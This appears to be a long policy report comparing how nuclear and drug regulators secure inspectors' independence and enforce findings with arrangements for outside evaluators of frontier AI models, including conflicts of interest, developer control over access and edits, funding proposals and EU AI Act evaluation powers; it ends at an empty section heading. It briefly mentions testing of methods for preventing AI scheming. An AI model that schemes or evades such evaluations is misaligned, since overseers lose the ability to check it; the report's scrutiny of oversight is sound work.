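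The result is strong evidence against letting a company both choose and pay its auditor. It is weaker evidence that random assignment alone would solve the problem, because an auditor who expects no checks can still save effort by inventing readings. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

### Where inspectors work next

An inspector who hopes for a job with the company may be lenient even if the government chose him and pays his salary. The NRC limits resident inspectors' postings to seven years, partly to stop them becoming too close to the people they inspect, and bars its staff from owning shares in the utilities. But rotation also removes inspectors when they best know the plant's equipment and its operators' habits.

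Federal law restricts what officials can do after they leave government. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter that they handled personally, such as one drug's application. Senior officials must also wait a year before they contact their old agency on anyone's behalf. But a former official can take a job with a company he regulated and advise it while a colleague deals with the agency.

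Many FDA reviewers who leave the agency go on to work for drug companies. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the *BMJ* that 15 of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA worked or consulted for drug companies. In 2018 Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 16 FDA medical reviewers who had worked on 28 approved drugs and then left. Eleven were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

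These are small samples, and a reviewer's later job doesn't prove that he was lenient towards his future employer. Research on other agencies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, and found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in office, perhaps to show off their skill. Whether an inspector gains more by being strict or lenient may depend on whether future employers want expertise or favourable treatment.

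The FDA also consults committees of outside experts on difficult drugs. Members must disclose their recent investments, grants and consulting work. The FDA can exclude someone with a conflict, or issue a waiver if it needs that person's knowledge. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but removing those members' votes would not have changed any outcome.

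Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that bias depended on the kind of financial tie. Members with no ties voted for a drug about 52 per cent of the time. Those with ties only to its manufacturer did so about 63 per cent of the time, while those with ties to both the manufacturer and its competitors showed no such bias. Disclosure rules also miss payments made after the vote. Piller found that, of 107 doctors who had voted on the drugs he studied, 40 later received more than $10,000 from the manufacturers or their competitors.

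### The dismissal of a nuclear commissioner

Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, run the NRC. They serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term had four years left, in a short email that gave no such reason. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law and long-standing precedent. Three weeks earlier, the president's executive order on the NRC had directed it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order calls for enforcing the NRC's deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can collect, so a slow and careful review could cost the agency money. The FDA's agreement with drug companies has no such automatic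 penalty.

E&E News reported in July 2025 that Adam Blake, an official from the president's cost-cutting programme, had told NRC leaders to expect to give a "rubber stamp" to reactor designs that the energy or defence departments had already tested.

The precedent Hanson referred to is *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. In May 2025 the Court let the president keep two members of other independent boards out of office while they sued, and in July it did the same with three consumer-safety commissioners. In December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the administration asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The NRC's statute uses the same three grounds for removal as the trade commission's, so the reasoning in *Slaughter* bears directly on nuclear commissioners.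 The protection remains in the statute, but the Court's interim orders had already made it unreliable.

The administration argues that voters can hold the government to account only if the president they elect controls the people who use its powers. That argument has some force for broad policy, such as how many reactors the country should build. It is weaker for deciding whether one plant's reactor lid is safe, because a commissioner who fears dismissal may give less weight to the evidence. Nobody has shown that Hanson's removal changed any particular decision.

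The FDA has never had comparable protection. The president can dismiss its commissioner at will, and in March 2025 the health department forced out Peter Marks, who had run the FDA's vaccine division since 2016. Funding an agency mostly through fees doesn't protect its leaders from dismissal.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator under its September 2026 commitment was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

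Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic told the press the work was too urgent to wait and that in the long run the money "should come from pooled or government sources".

Accenture also makes money when businesses adopt Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the companies set up a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). A critical report on Claude could therefore make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell Claude to clients. Accenture is less dependent on one developer because it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025)), but that gives it a stake in the whole industry's sales. NPR found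 that neither company's press release about the evaluations mentioned the possible conflict.

Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, but no such law applies to AI evaluators.

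On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. They asked that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and that no payment depend on what they find. Accenture's consulting work fails the second condition on any ordinary reading. The published terms don't show that its pay depends on its findings, but an evaluator still has a reason to please a client that can decline to rehire it.

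### METR's unpaid work

METR meets the letter's conditions much better. It refuses payment from AI companies and their employees, and it examined Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. The agreement still let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

METR has disclosed other pressures. It wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' computing power give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It rents space in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with developers' employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and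 staff.

Free computing deserves more attention because a developer can withdraw it. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a charitable grant while it lasts, but only partly controls credits from a technology provider. In the African projects they studied, groups that designed their own tests but lacked control over computing and models had at most partial independence. METR is richer and better known than those groups, but it could hardly examine Anthropic's unreleased models on donated money alone.

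Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, said people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with those they assess. The NRC has the same problem with engineers who trained in the industry, but it can move an inspector to another plant. An evaluator who stops assessing Anthropic has only a handful of other frontier developers to assess.

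Anthropic and OpenAI discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would protect the companies' secrets but make evaluators more dependent on developers, because an evaluator that could serve only one developer at a time would have more to lose by offending it.

OpenAI's evaluators differ in how closely their interests match the company's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will provide computing, devices and a workspace. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but a company that recently discussed selling itself to a developer is a poor choice to judge that developer's safety.

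Apollo Research has already worked with OpenAI on joint projects to test the company's methods for preventing scheming. That experience should help Apollo ask better questions, but if it now finds a fault that those projects missed, it will have to criticise some of its own work. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessments.

### Developers choose their evaluators

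Anthropic and OpenAI decide which organisations to let in, whoever pays. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could use them to keep out a difficult person, as Iran did when it withdrew its acceptance of experienced nuclear inspectors.

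Transluce has some protection if it and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions. It can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. The committee outranks the managers whose work Transluce is examining, but it is part of the organisation under examination. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can publish the refusal.

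Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that has tried to give evaluators a common position. Its voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation: adequate access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Evaluators that adopt it answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and any conflicts of interest.

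Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to test the model's biological abilities in five business days, although the AEF-1 standard says that independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the test and in the end got four days. It reported these limits in an early AEF-1 disclosure, which informed readers but didn't get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A company could replace an evaluator that refuses bad terms with one that accepts them.

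### A common fund

Most proposed reforms would stop the developer from choosing and paying its own evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Developers could set this up without a new law, and it would provide steadier funding than charity. However, any company could leave if it disliked the results, and the founders would help decide how the fund worked.

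Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory levy. A fund administrator, separate from the developers and the body that approves evaluators, would collect the money and assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and a committee would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completed stages of work, regardless of whether the results were favourable or how many faults they found.

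The plan also sets money aside to repeat important evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. This resembles the technicians' return visits more than any other change tested in Gujarat. Repeat evaluations would be harder to do well in AI, where two competent teams might test the same model differently and disagree without either having cheated.

Existing funds offer partial precedents. In the United States, public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. But the companies still choose and pay those auditors, so Kalkar and colleagues propose something stronger than the law they cite. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Board members don't work for Meta, but the trust needs more money from the company to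 continue.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has a better record than one might expect from its funding. The US government and vehicle makers pay for it jointly, but one committee chooses the research and another reviews the results. In 2000 it confirmed an earlier finding that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, a result unwelcome to the car industry.

One weakness of the levy is that a few frontier AI developers would supply most of the fund, whereas hundreds of companies pay fees to the FDA. If the law needed regular renewal, the developers could negotiate over its terms much as drug makers do, and their small number would make it easier to coordinate. Kalkar and some of her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might receive money from such a fund, though they acknowledge that most of the bodies their plan needs don't exist yet.

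### Assigned evaluators and public ones

Even without a new fund, someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank or other firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. When the authority appoints the reviewer, the firm can't choose a lenient one.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could measure smoke. A biologist from SecureBio can't take over an analysis of a model's internal computations. For some questions, only two or three teams may be qualified, and a developer would usually know which ones to expect.

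Stein and colleagues want public bodies involved in the most critical tests. For other work, they suggest appointing private auditors from a pool, and they would fund the system from both taxes and industry fees. Public evaluators don't need to win the next contract, and the law could give them access that developers couldn't withdraw. But they would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies can be slower and less flexible than private ones.

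They would also be open to political pressure. The SEC appoints the accounting board's members. It removed the board's chairman in 2021 and asked his successor to resign in 2025, each time soon after the presidency had changed parties. The board's funding was secure both times, because the law required companies to pay its fees.

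## Influence: how a finding changes what the developer does

An inspector with a secure budget and a protected job can still write a report that the company ignores. In the nuclear and drug industries, findings change what companies do in four ways. A regulator can withhold permission to start, order a company to stop, or impose penalties that increase with the seriousness of the fault. A body with no legal power can press a company's directors, insurers or customers to act.

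### Permission to build a reactor or sell a drug

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the NRC. The agency's staff review the applicant's safety analysis, and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, publishes its own opinion. For a new plant, the commissioners have usually made the final decision. To approve it, they need reasonable assurance that the plant will give the public "adequate protection", a standard that the Atomic Energy Act doesn't express as a number.

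The burden of proof is on the company, as it is for a new drug. In January 2022 the NRC turned down Oklo, a start-up that had applied 22 months earlier to build a small reactor in Idaho. It did so because Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents and the equipment that would control them.

Approval can take longer than refusal. Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the commissioners voted four to one in favour in February 2012. Gregory Jaczko, then the chairman, voted against because he wanted a binding commitment to apply the lessons of the Fukushima accident. Southern still could not load fuel until the NRC found that the finished reactor met every acceptance criterion, which it did for the first reactor in August 2022. The 18-month limit set in 2025 is less than half the time Southern's licence took.

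Senior scientists at the FDA normally decide whether to approve a new drug. The law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works. The FDA has six or ten months to review a new compound, starting after a 60-day check that the application is complete. A company that gets a complete response letter normally has a year to answer it, and a substantial new submission starts another review of up to six months.

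The AI Now Institute calls this control over entry to the market the FDA's "big stick". It works because the company has spent years on the drug and hasn't yet earned anything from it. This control can also harm patients, who go without a good drug if the FDA wrongly refuses or delays it. These patients are harder to identify than people injured by a bad drug, so the FDA may hear less about this kind of mistake.

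### Stopping something that has already started

The FDA can stop a clinical trial by telephone, with an order called a *clinical hold*. The head of the division that reviews the drug can impose one if the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it aren't qualified, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. The division head can also hold a phase 2 or 3 trial if its design clearly can't achieve the trial's aims. During a hold, the company may not recruit anyone else, and patients already in the trial normally stop taking the drug unless the FDA decides that stopping would be more dangerous.

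The FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to reply, and the trial can't go ahead until the FDA agrees. Companies often take much longer than that to gather their answers. In November 2022 the FDA put a hold on a proposed American trial of a gene-editing treatment for high cholesterol made by Verve Therapeutics. It asked for more laboratory data and for results from patients whom Verve was already treating in New Zealand and Britain, where the hold did not apply. It lifted the hold in October 2023.

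Taking an approved drug off the market is much slower, because the manufacturer has a right to a hearing. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that the company run a further trial. By 2019 that trial had failed to show a benefit. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval. The hearing took place two years later, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023.

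The NRC can act faster against a reactor that is already running. If public safety requires it, the agency can make an order effective at once, and the owner has to comply while contesting it.

### Advice the FDA rejected: aducanumab

The FDA's committees of outside experts discuss drugs and vote in public, but their votes don't bind the agency. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Joseph Daval and colleagues compared committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions. The agency approved 97 per cent of the drugs that committees had supported but turned down only 67 per cent of those they had opposed.

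Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, is the best-known case in which the FDA approved a drug against its committee's advice. Biogen stopped two large, identical trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. When it analysed the complete data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. Scans showed swelling or bleeding in the brains of about 40 per cent of patients on the high dose, though most had no symptoms.

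In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that it clears deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned in protest.

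In December 2021, experts at the European Medicines Agency recommended against approving the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, which insures most older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024. Medicare and the European agency made their own assessments, so nobody can say how much the committee's vote influenced them. But the members had publicly explained what was wrong with the evidence, so an insurer could read their reasons when deciding whether to pay.

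### From a broken pump to a colour

Most faults at a nuclear plant are too small to justify closing it. Under its graded *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC estimates how much such a fault raised the risk of an accident and inspects the plant more heavily if the increase was large.

Suppose that a plant's emergency cooling pump could not have worked for 73 days because staff had neglected its maintenance. Engineers start with a computer model of the plant that combines the failure rates of its parts. With the pump working, the model puts the chance of damage to the reactor core at 20 in a million a year. Without the pump, the chance is 80 in a million, so the fault added 60 in a million for as long as it lasted. The 73 days, which include the time spent on repairs, are a fifth of a year:

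(80 − 20) × 73 ÷ 365 = 12 in a million

The agency then reads off a colour. The thresholds in NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) are:

| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | NRC's description |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Very low significance |
| White | Above 1 and up to 10 in a million | Low |
| Yellow | Above 10 and up to 100 in a million | Moderate |
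| Red | Above 100 in a million | High |

The finding about the neglected pump is Yellow. If the pump had been out of order for 50 days, the result would have been about 8 in a million, which is White. The NRC uses thresholds ten times lower for the chance of a large, early release of radioactivity.

The colour decides which column of the *action matrix* the plant goes into. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the columns as revised in May:

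| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the company identified itself | Normal inspection |
| 2 | Any other White result | The company analyses the cause, and inspectors check its analysis |
| 3 | One Yellow | A broader inspection, and a meeting between the NRC's regional head and senior managers |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | A much larger inspection, an outside review of attitudes to safety, written commitments and a meeting with the commissioners |
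| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not run |

The plant with the broken pump enters column 3. If inspectors find a second Yellow fault before they have closed the first, the plant moves to column 4 and stays there until it has met its written commitments, even if inspectors have already closed every finding.

The NRC doesn't fine a company for the colour itself, though it can impose fines for deliberate violations, obstruction and faults that caused actual harm, which it deals with separately. The penalty in the action matrix is mainly extra inspection, which the company pays for, and managers' time. By May 2015 the agency's staff had spent about 61,000 hours, including about 45,000 on inspection, on Fort Calhoun, a troubled plant in Nebraska, since placing it under a special process for closed plants, according to an NRC presentation (2015). At the NRC's 2025 hourly fee,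 the inspection alone would cost more than $14 million.

Few plants get that far. Davies (2026) reports that five of 95 US reactors were in column 2 for 2025. One was V.C. Summer in South Carolina, which received another White finding in July 2026. According to Marlin's (2026) summary of the decision on a forum for nuclear workers, staff had done no preventive maintenance on a linkage in an emergency pump since 2017, and the pump failed a test in 2025.

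### Two disputes at Arkansas Nuclear One

The calculation's inputs leave room for argument, even though it looks objective. On 31 March 2013 a temporary crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant, and dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons. Nobody had properly tested the crane under load. The accident killed one worker, injured eight others and damaged electrical equipment that both reactors needed.

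The NRC at first rated the fault Red for Unit 1 and Yellow for Unit 2. Entergy, the operator, then argued that workers would have had a 90 per cent chance of restoring power to Unit 1's cooling pumps before the water in the core boiled away. The agency lowered Unit 1 to Yellow after this evidence, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Crane accident had substantial safety significance reports US regulator*. A single Red would have put the unit straight into column 4, so its placement depended largely on Entergy's estimate.

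The accident also exposed badly maintained flood barriers. Entergy calculated that they had added 1.36 in a million to Unit 2's yearly risk, which would make the finding White, and less to Unit 1's, which would make it Green. The NRC instead used its qualitative method, which it keeps for cases where a calculation can't give a reasonable estimate in time, and told Entergy in January 2015 that the finding was Yellow for both units. With two Yellow findings each, the units went into column 4 that March. They returned to column 1 in June 2018.

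The company therefore faced real consequences, but they came slowly. The NRC's letter *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014) confirmed the ratings for the crane accident almost 15 months after it happened. The agency now aims to settle such ratings within 255 days of identifying the fault.

An operator has a strong incentive to contest a rating, and it usually knows its own plant better than the NRC does. In 2023 the NRC gave V.C. Summer a preliminary Yellow finding for a faulty emergency generator, then lowered it to White after the owner supplied more information, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*. Such reductions may correct cautious first estimates. But a company that thinks a rating is too low has no reason to say so, and the public rarely has the data to argue for a higher one.

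The May 2026 revision made the system more lenient in some respects. Previously, three White results in the same area of safety could put a plant in column 3, whereas now any number of them leaves it in column 2. A White fault that the company itself finds no longer changes the plant's column. This rewards companies for looking for faults, but it also reduces outside checking of the repair.

The new rules also limit inspectors' discretion. Equipment that protects a plant from floods, earthquakes or storms can be degraded for up to 14 days and the fault will still rate Green, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). NRC staff who think the criteria give the wrong rating must take the case to a review board, and a headquarters director must approve any exception. This should make ratings more consistent between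 regions, but it also makes it harder for inspectors to act on suspicions that don't fit the criteria.

### The FDA's enforcement ladder

The FDA has no equivalent of the NRC's risk calculation for drug factories. Its officials judge how serious the faults are and whether the company is likely to correct them, and they can take progressively stronger action:

1. The company usually answers the investigators' observations on Form 483 within 15 working days.
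2. If the answer is inadequate or the faults are serious, the FDA sends a *warning letter* and publishes it. It can also refuse to approve new drugs from the factory until the company has corrected the problems.
3. For a foreign factory, the FDA can issue an *import alert*, which tells border officials to detain the products without testing them. The law requires only that a product "appear" to violate the rules, and a failed inspection can be enough.
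4. The government can ask a court to seize products or stop production. These cases often end in a *consent decree*, a settlement that a judge can enforce. The company may have to stop making some drugs, hire outside experts and pay a large sum.
5. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did against Ranbaxy's American subsidiary. The FDA can also bar people or companies from the industry, sometimes for life.

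The FDA can skip steps in an emergency, but most cases end at an early step. Investigators give a Form 483 to several hundred drug factories in a typical year. The agency sent roughly 100 warning letters a year about drug manufacturing in 2023 and 2024, and it takes only a handful of drug makers to court in most years. These numbers don't show whether cases end early because companies correct their faults promptly or because the FDA is reluctant to go further.

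The FDA's threats are less credible when patients depend on a factory's drugs. In late 2022 its investigators visited a plant in India owned by Intas, which made about half of the cisplatin, a common cancer drug, used in the United States. They found bags of torn records and learned that an employee had poured acid on some of them. Intas suspended production, and by the spring of 2023 American hospitals were rationing cisplatin. The FDA put the factory on its import alert list that June but exempted several drugs that were in short supply.

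ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2025 that the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from such bans since 2013. Each exemption may have been the right choice for patients, since a cancer drug of doubtful quality can be better than none. But a manufacturer that knows its product is irreplaceable has less reason to fear an inspection.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

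The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 began with a minor fault and grew worse when a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, but nobody had told the operators at Three Mile Island. In October a presidential commission led by John Kemeny urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities had already agreed to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened that December.

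INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. About every two years it sends a team of roughly twenty people, some from other utilities, to each plant for about two weeks. They watch the staff work and compare it with the industry's best practice, whereas the NRC checks whether a plant meets legal requirements. The team then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

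The reports and grades are confidential, which may make staff more open with reviewers but also prevents people who live near the plant from finding out its grade. Chief executives of other utilities can find it out. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in the 1980s and early 1990s, described annual meetings at which its president showed the chief executives how each utility had scored, so one whose plant had done badly had to sit among the people whose opinion mattered most to him.

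The grades also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, so they share the cost of each other's losses. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

### Peach Bottom: operators asleep in the control room

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. INPO found signs of decline there in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. A year later it judged the plant's standards "unacceptably low" and gave it the lowest grade. The executives had become so defensive that Zack Pate, INPO's president, sent them a special letter about it before visiting them privately in April 1986.

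The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for repeated mistakes by operators, and it wrote to the chairman about the staff's complacency. The company drew up improvement programmes and reorganised its managers. INPO raised the grade slightly, to 4, that autumn.

The company also placed six engineers from General Electric on the operators' shifts to encourage more professional behaviour. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty and told the company's managers. When the managers did nothing effective, the engineers told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down.

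In its plan to restart the plant, Philadelphia Electric blamed the problems mainly on the operators. INPO thought the causes lay at headquarters. In August Pate told a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO inspected again in September and returned the plant to the lowest grade.

In December the company reluctantly let an INPO manager read its interviews with staff. They filled about seven inches of paper, and nobody had written an analysis of them. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and at least one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

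On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the chairman of the board's committee, in a letter now in the NRC's public records. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said that the company had punished people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He supplied copies for every member of the board, and asked the chief executive to send others to NEIL, to the utilities that owned shares in the plant, and to senior NRC officials.

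John Austin, the company's president, resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Joseph Paquette, the new chairman and chief executive, and a new head of nuclear operations later reported to the NRC's commissioners on the recovery. That August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, which it described as its largest penalty for a utility. It allowed the first reactor to restart in April 1989.

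Pate and the company disagreed about how much outside checking the plant needed. He thought managers were adding so many monitors and committees that supervisors would lose their authority, and that the operators behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers. But those engineers had exposed the sleeping, which INPO's own reviews had not. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) kept independent assessment at every level up to the board.

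### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on INPO, Rees argued that after Three Mile Island, every utility knew that a serious accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. Each therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their plants, and to accept criticism from an institute that spoke for the whole group. Utilities also have a financial stake in each other's safety because, under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

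Rees's argument explains why rivals share information about their mistakes and lend each other staff for inspections. This cooperation was easier for utilities than it would be for drug makers, because most utilities sold electricity in separate regions and lost nothing when another company's plant improved.

Critics of self-regulation object that INPO's persuasion works because the NRC can close a plant. Rees himself recognised how much INPO relied on the NRC, and the order of events at Peach Bottom supports the objection. INPO gave the company clear warnings for more than two years before the shutdown, including its lowest grade, but the executives kept their jobs. Austin resigned after the reactors had stood idle for ten months, during which the company earned nothing from them and had to get electricity elsewhere.

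The change in leadership took more than the NRC's order. For months after it, the company still treated the matter as a problem with its operators. The commissioners rejected that explanation in September 1987, and Pate then made the case against senior management to every director, in terms a regulator might have hesitated to use. The evidence fits a combined effect, in which the shutdown gave the board a reason to listen and INPO told it whom to hold responsible. Because the NRC and INPO acted at the same time, one case isn't enough to separate their contributions.

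The same difficulty affects claims about the whole industry. American plants have become much safer since 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years and operators gained experience.

### Which findings need a number

The NRC's colour scale needs a measurable standard, which requires a model of the plant, records of how often its parts fail and an agreed threshold. Without these, an operator could dispute every increase in inspection as arbitrary. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the agency still had to rely on judgement for the flood barriers.

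Licences, drug approvals and clinical holds need a written standard and an official with the power to refuse, but not an estimate of how likely a disaster is. The NRC rejected Oklo's application because information was missing, and closed Peach Bottom because operators were sleeping on duty, in breach of its rules. Neither decision required a probability.

Pressure without legal force can work with even less precise findings. Pate complained mainly that senior managers were defensive and held nobody to account, which no instrument can measure. He needed directors who would read his letter and had the power to replace the people he criticised. A grade from 1 to 5 is enough for an insurer to set a premium. The public can apply pressure only if it learns of the finding, and INPO has kept its findings on almost every other plant confidential.

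## Legal powers over AI developers

No federal law in the United States requires an AI developer to let anyone examine its models, although a few states have begun to require reports and audits. METR and Apollo Research therefore have no federal regulator to back them as the NRC backed Zack Pate in nuclear power. Pate could embarrass Philadelphia Electric's directors, but only the NRC could shut their reactors. The European Union has gone furthest by allowing its executive, the European Commission, to demand documents, test a model and require a company to withdraw it.

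### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The Commission's *AI Office* supervises them and has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Companies have extra duties for the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing *systemic risk*.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission start by requesting the documents that the Act makes a company keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. The company "shall supply" the information and remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers wrote the answer.

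If a developer's answers aren't enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an API or other means, including its source code.

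*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, sets out what this access could include. Evaluators may get access to the model's weights and the computers that run it, and may be able to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. They may also get access to everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to use OpenAI's devices, so OpenAI could in principle have seen what they were looking at.

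The Commission selects the experts through a public call or from its scientific panel, and must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. The company can object, giving reasons, but cannot veto the selection. METR's unpaid agreements with developers would presumably count as contracts, so the Commission would have to weigh METR's experience against its ties to those developers.

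A company that refuses access, withholds information or gives misleading answers risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

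Under Article 93, the Commission may request safety measures if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores a request can face the same fine.

The July regulation adds a faster power, similar to the FDA's clinical hold. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. None of the four articles mentions this power, so a company that received such an order might ask the EU's courts whether the Commission was entitled to create the power.

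The articles also contain no provision on entering offices or interviewing staff, which NRC inspectors do every day, and they don't oblige the Commission to publish an evaluation. The rules on secrets are closer to the NRC's. In formal proceedings a company can mark passages as confidential, but the Commission decides whether the claim is justified and can disclose even a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. Under these rules, Anthropic would not have the final say that it had on METR's November report.

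### The first requests and the dispute over testing

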